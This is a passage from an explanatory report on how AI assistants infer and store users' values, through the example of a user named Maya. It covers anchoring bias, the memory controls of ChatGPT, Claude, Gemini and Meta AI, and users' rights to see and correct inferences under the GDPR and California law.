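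Anchoring can also make a system seem more accurate than it is. In an experiment with jokes, researchers raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions, and people's ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star the prediction was changed. Suppose Maya would give a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 4.5. If seeing the prediction shifts her rating at the same rate, she gives the film about 3.5 stars. The error falls from 1.5 stars to about 1, although the system has learned nothing about her. A calibration test for inferred values would have the same problem if people answered after seeing the system's guesses.

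*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that algorithms did poorly at removing anchoring bias from ratings after they were collected, probably because the bias varies between users and items. It recommends preventing the bias when collecting the ratings, and reports that some interface designs reduce it.

### The case for giving the user the last word

People's agreement is therefore imperfect evidence, but there are still good reasons to let Maya overrule her profile. She knows things the assistant doesn't, including conversations it never saw and plans she hasn't acted on. However, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes research suggesting that people are often unaware of the thoughts and emotions that lead to their decisions. Maya may misjudge why she refused the promotion, but she may still know more about it than the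 assistant, which has only two facts about her.

A second argument is that people have a right to define themselves. The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that we often answer questions about our own attitudes by making up our minds rather than by observing ourselves. If someone asks Maya whether her family comes first, she may think about what her parents need and what she wants from her career, then decide. Her answer is partly a commitment, and evidence about her past choices can't refute a commitment to choose differently. An assistant that kept treating her as the person she used to be could make it harder for her to change.

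People also have aims that their behavior doesn't show. One Deezer participant was sad to see no mention of Carioca funk and Afrobeat, genres they loved but rarely played because they didn't know how to find good tracks. A profile based on past listening would leave out the music this person most needed help finding. Arustashvili and Balog describe readable profiles as a move "beyond pure behaviorism", toward recommending with users instead of for them.

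A user's correction may not make a profile more accurate, because it may be mistaken, flattering or a response to the system's own suggestion. Some users may also want an outside view of themselves, which they won't get if the assistant just repeats what they say.

These arguments conflict less if the system separates how it should treat Maya from what is true of her. Suppose she writes, "My career comes first now," and then turns down two more jobs in other cities. The assistant should keep showing her distant jobs, because she has told it what she wants to consider, but it can still forecast only a 20% chance that she will accept the next one. If it removed the jobs because of that forecast, it would override her correction without telling her. It also shouldn't raise the forecast to 100% because of what she wrote, since her statement doesn't guarantee what she will do.

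The assistant can store Maya's instruction and its own forecast separately, and let her see both. It would use the instruction to choose which jobs to show her. The forecast would be useful if, for example, she were about to pay a deposit on a flat in another city. The assistant could remind her that she has turned down three moves, ask whether anything has changed, and leave the decision to her.

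Maya has authority over how the assistant treats her, but not over every fact or over other people's interests. If she says she has always been fair to her brother, the assistant doesn't have to assume this is true when she asks for advice about a quarrel with him.

### Collecting answers without suggesting them

The simplest precaution is for Maya's assistant to save her answer to an open question before it shows its guess. If she changes her answer after seeing the guess, the assistant should keep both versions, because she may have remembered something or the guess may have influenced her. Koo and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of chat logs.

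Asking first takes longer, because Maya has to think of an answer instead of approving one. For a minor entry, the assistant could show a list of levels with none selected, unlike the interface in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments. It could also offer rival claims worded equally favorably, so that neither makes her sound selfish, such as "You'd turn down a better job to stay near your family" and "You'd move away for a better job."

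A company could measure the remaining effect of suggestion by adding other people's entries to the profiles of a sample of consenting users, as in the music study. If users accepted 85% of their own entries and 60% of the others, the high acceptance rate would mostly reflect how easy the entries were to agree with. The company could also compare what users endorsed with their later choices, although a mismatch wouldn't prove an endorsement wrong if it concerned an aim the user hadn't yet acted on.

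A profile should also record how the system obtained each answer. "Maya said this unprompted", "Maya selected this from four options" and "Maya accepted this after seeing our guess" describe different amounts of evidence, and a reader can't tell which applies if the entry is marked only "confirmed by user". If the assistant asks again six months later, it should again get her answer before showing her the old entry, because otherwise her earlier answer will anchor the new one.

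## Memory controls and legal rights over inferred values

Maya can correct a guess about her values only if she can find it. How much she can see depends on the memory settings her assistant offers and on what her local law requires companies to disclose.

### Saved facts, summaries and fresh inferences

A chat assistant can draw on three kinds of information about a user. A saved fact is a single entry, such as "turned down a promotion in another city". A generated summary is text that a model writes from many conversations and keeps updating, and it might include "close to her family". A fresh inference is a conclusion the model reaches while writing a single reply. For example, it might read about the user's parents and leave distant jobs off a list.

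Memory settings cover saved facts and summaries, but an inference made while answering a request may never appear in either. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for something fun to do with their family. Meta AI bases its suggestion on the home location in their Facebook profile, the videos by country artists they recently watched, and a stored memory. The user can delete the memory, but their inferred taste for country music may have no entry to delete.

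### What four assistants let users see and change

The table below summarizes OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and a help page from Meta that seems older than the others. Some controls vary by plan or region.

| Assistant | What users can read | What they can change | Sources shown with replies |
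|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories and a generated summary | Correct or delete entries, or switch memory off | Chats, memories, files or emails that contributed |
| Claude | A list of topics | Edit or delete any topic, or pause or reset memory | Links to past chats |
| Gemini | A generated summary and the user's own instructions | Add, edit or delete details, or switch memory off | Labels or explanations in some replies |
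| Meta AI | A list of remembered details | Delete details | None mentioned |

None of these help pages mentions a confidence level for any entry. The sources shown with a reply identify the material the model used, but not the reasoning that led from it to a conclusion. If Maya saw a link to the chat about her Sunday visits, she might work out why the assistant had listed only local jobs, but she wouldn't learn that the visits supported only a 57% forecast.

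The displays can also be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may omit details and its list of sources may not include every factor behind a reply. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini may occasionally show its "Your saved info" label by mistake. Anthropic says users can see everything Claude remembers, but this covers stored topics, not the conclusions the model draws from them in a particular reply.

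Deleting an entry doesn't always delete the evidence behind it. In ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can survive after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to something but doesn't delete the original source. If Maya turns ChatGPT's memory off and then on again, it may create new memories from her old chats. Gemini's optional Personal Intelligence feature draws on services such as Gmail and YouTube. To remove something it learned there, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app. An assistant could therefore remake a guess that Maya deleted, using the same evidence. Instagram's Your Algorithm reduces this risk by storing users' edits separately and giving them precedence.

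The companies also treat sensitive subjects differently. By default, Claude doesn't store topics such as religious beliefs or politics. If users opt in, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on these topics. Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize replies when Memory is on. Meta (2025) announced that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalize content and ads, though it doesn't use those about political, religious or philosophical views to show ads. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that users can't opt out of the personalization.

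"Family before career" probably wouldn't count as a sensitive topic under any of these policies, although a model might infer Maya's religion from it. She can keep a conversation out of memory with a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude.

### Inferences as personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has considered how far this covers judgments about people. In *YS* (2014), it held that the facts about an applicant in a residence permit file were the applicant's personal data, but that the legal analysis itself was not. In *Nowak* (2017), it took a broader view and held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments as well as objective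 facts.

The Court has also considered probabilities. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it treated a credit agency's estimate of whether someone would repay a loan as profiling under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on access that people's right to see their data extends to inferred data, including the results of personalization. A stored claim that Maya puts family first is therefore very likely her personal data, whether or not it is true. This gives her several rights:

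| GDPR article | What Maya can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5, accuracy | Reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data | Accuracy depends on what the data is for |
| 15, access | A copy of the data, including stored inferences | An unrecorded inference leaves nothing to copy |
| 16, rectification | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | She may have to provide evidence |
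| 18, restriction | A pause in most uses of the data while the company checks its accuracy | The pause is temporary |
| 21, objection | An end to the processing, including profiling | It applies only to some legal grounds, and the company may have compelling reasons to continue |

The right to object applies when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" or on a public task, and it is absolute for direct marketing. Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, so users can stop that processing by withdrawing consent instead. But Google also cites legitimate interests for customizing its services with past conversations, and the right to object could apply there. Users can also ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's replies.

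### Special protection for beliefs

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The data doesn't have to state the belief outright. In *OT*, a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 applied to publishing the name of an official's partner because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation.

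Article 9 can cover a mistaken inference too. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned Facebook's collection of data about visits to other websites. The Court said the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. If Maya's assistant wrongly recorded that she visits her parents for religious reasons, showing that she is an atheist wouldn't exempt the company from Article 9.

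The GDPR doesn't define "philosophical beliefs", so it is less clear which values count. A settled moral objection to assisted dying seems a stronger candidate than a wish to live near one's parents. The belief that grown children ought to look after their parents lies somewhere in between, and a company that stored it would have to decide how to treat it without a precise test.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

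The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive characteristic. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, this would have removed protection for political opinions inferred from browsing. The Commission dropped the change from its final proposal, as Mondaq reports, but proposed new exceptions to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems.

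The proposal would also give companies more grounds to reject requests for access. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for a request by claiming it is abusive or presuming the person already knows the information. This could make it harder for Maya to find an inference that her memory settings don't show.

On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and add safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. Negotiations on a final text could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position. The amendments were still proposals, so the existing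 GDPR rules continued to apply.

### Correcting a 57% forecast

Suppose Maya puts her career first, but her profile reads "puts family before career". She can ask the company to correct this false statement. If the entry instead reads "57% chance that she puts family before career", it may accurately describe what the evidence supported at the time, even though the more likely conclusion was wrong.

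EU regulators discussed a similar case in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. A medical system places a patient in a group more likely to develop heart disease, and the patient never develops it. Under the guidelines, the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate, since it only described a higher risk. The patient can still add a supplementary statement, such as one citing the result of a more advanced system that uses more information.

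*Nowak* suggests where to look for errors in an opinion. A candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct a wrong answer after the exam, because the answer accurately records what the candidate knew. But the data would be inaccurate if someone mixed up two candidates' papers, or if a comment misrecorded the examiner's assessment.

In the same way, Maya could challenge the facts behind the forecast, perhaps because the assistant confused her visits with those of another person who uses her account. She could also challenge the calculation, for example if the assistant had counted four Sunday visits as four separate clues. Calibration data could show that the system's forecasts were generally too high, but not what was true of Maya. Challenging a forecast on that basis would be a new use of the accuracy principle.

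Maya's own account is also evidence. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about gender identity in a public register, the Court held that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that a record is wrong but can't demand proof of surgery. A company has few ways to check what someone values, so her statement may be the best evidence available. Under the assumptions in the previous section, her denial would lower the forecast from 57% to 5%.

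The right correction depends on what the entry is for. The 57% figure accurately records what the assistant estimated in March and can stay in an archive, but it is out of date as a guide to which jobs to show her now. The company should record her denial, recalculate the forecast and stop using the old figure. Replacing it with "puts career before family" would overstate her denial if she had said only that family wasn't her reason for refusing the promotion.

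Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection under the UK's version of the GDPR, supports keeping the uncertainty in the record. The regulator says that an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it concerns disagrees with it, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion. For AI systems, it advises companies to label inferences as statistically informed guesses and record where they came from. An assistant that stored its guess about Maya as a plain fact would not be following this advice.

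### California's rules on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes and similar traits. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that businesses must disclose these inferences on request even if they generated them internally. Businesses don't have to reveal trade secrets, so a user could learn that a company has inferred family is their top priority without learning how its algorithm works.

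The attorney general's reading applies to inferences used to build a profile. An inference that affects one reply and then disappears is a harder case, as it is in Europe. The law's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer. That wording fits Maya's messages better than it fits the company's conclusions about her.

Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. Under the state's regulations, a business must consider all the circumstances, and may refuse if the contested information is "more likely than not accurate". Taken literally, this test would let a company keep the inference that Maya "puts family before career" if it gave that a 57% probability. But her request is one of the circumstances the company must consider, and if her denial lowers the forecast to 5%, it can no longer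 refuse on that ground.

The test is harder to apply when the entry contains a probability. A company could argue that "57% chance" more likely than not reports its model's estimate accurately, even if the claim about Maya is false.

California also gives people a right to limit some uses of sensitive information, including information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs. Unlike the GDPR's list, California's doesn't name political opinions. The right doesn't apply to sensitive information that a business handles without aiming to infer characteristics about a person.

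### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people's data better than it protects them from the conclusions companies draw. They proposed a right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions.

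Before making such inferences, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, people could challenge unreasonable inferences. In Maya's case, the company would have to defend using visits to her parents to decide which jobs she sees. It would also need evidence that the method worked. An average might not be enough, as the earlier example of weekly visitors showed.

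Companies could object that the explanations would expose trade secrets, and that a right to suppress opinions about people would conflict with freedom of expression. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that such interests would limit the right. Another objection is that existing law already provides some of the proposed protection. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle can apply to opinions, and the Court's later rulings on Article 9 extended protection to sensitive inferences. But the proposal isn't redundant, because those rulings don't require a company to justify its methods in advance.

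"Reasonable" is also hard to define for a probabilistic claim. How carefully an inference was tested doesn't determine whether it is true of Maya. Assistants make so many inferences that companies could realistically justify them only by type, so users would have to find individual errors themselves. Testing whether inferences about beliefs are reliable would also require asking some users what they believe, which would mean collecting more of the data that Article 9 restricts.
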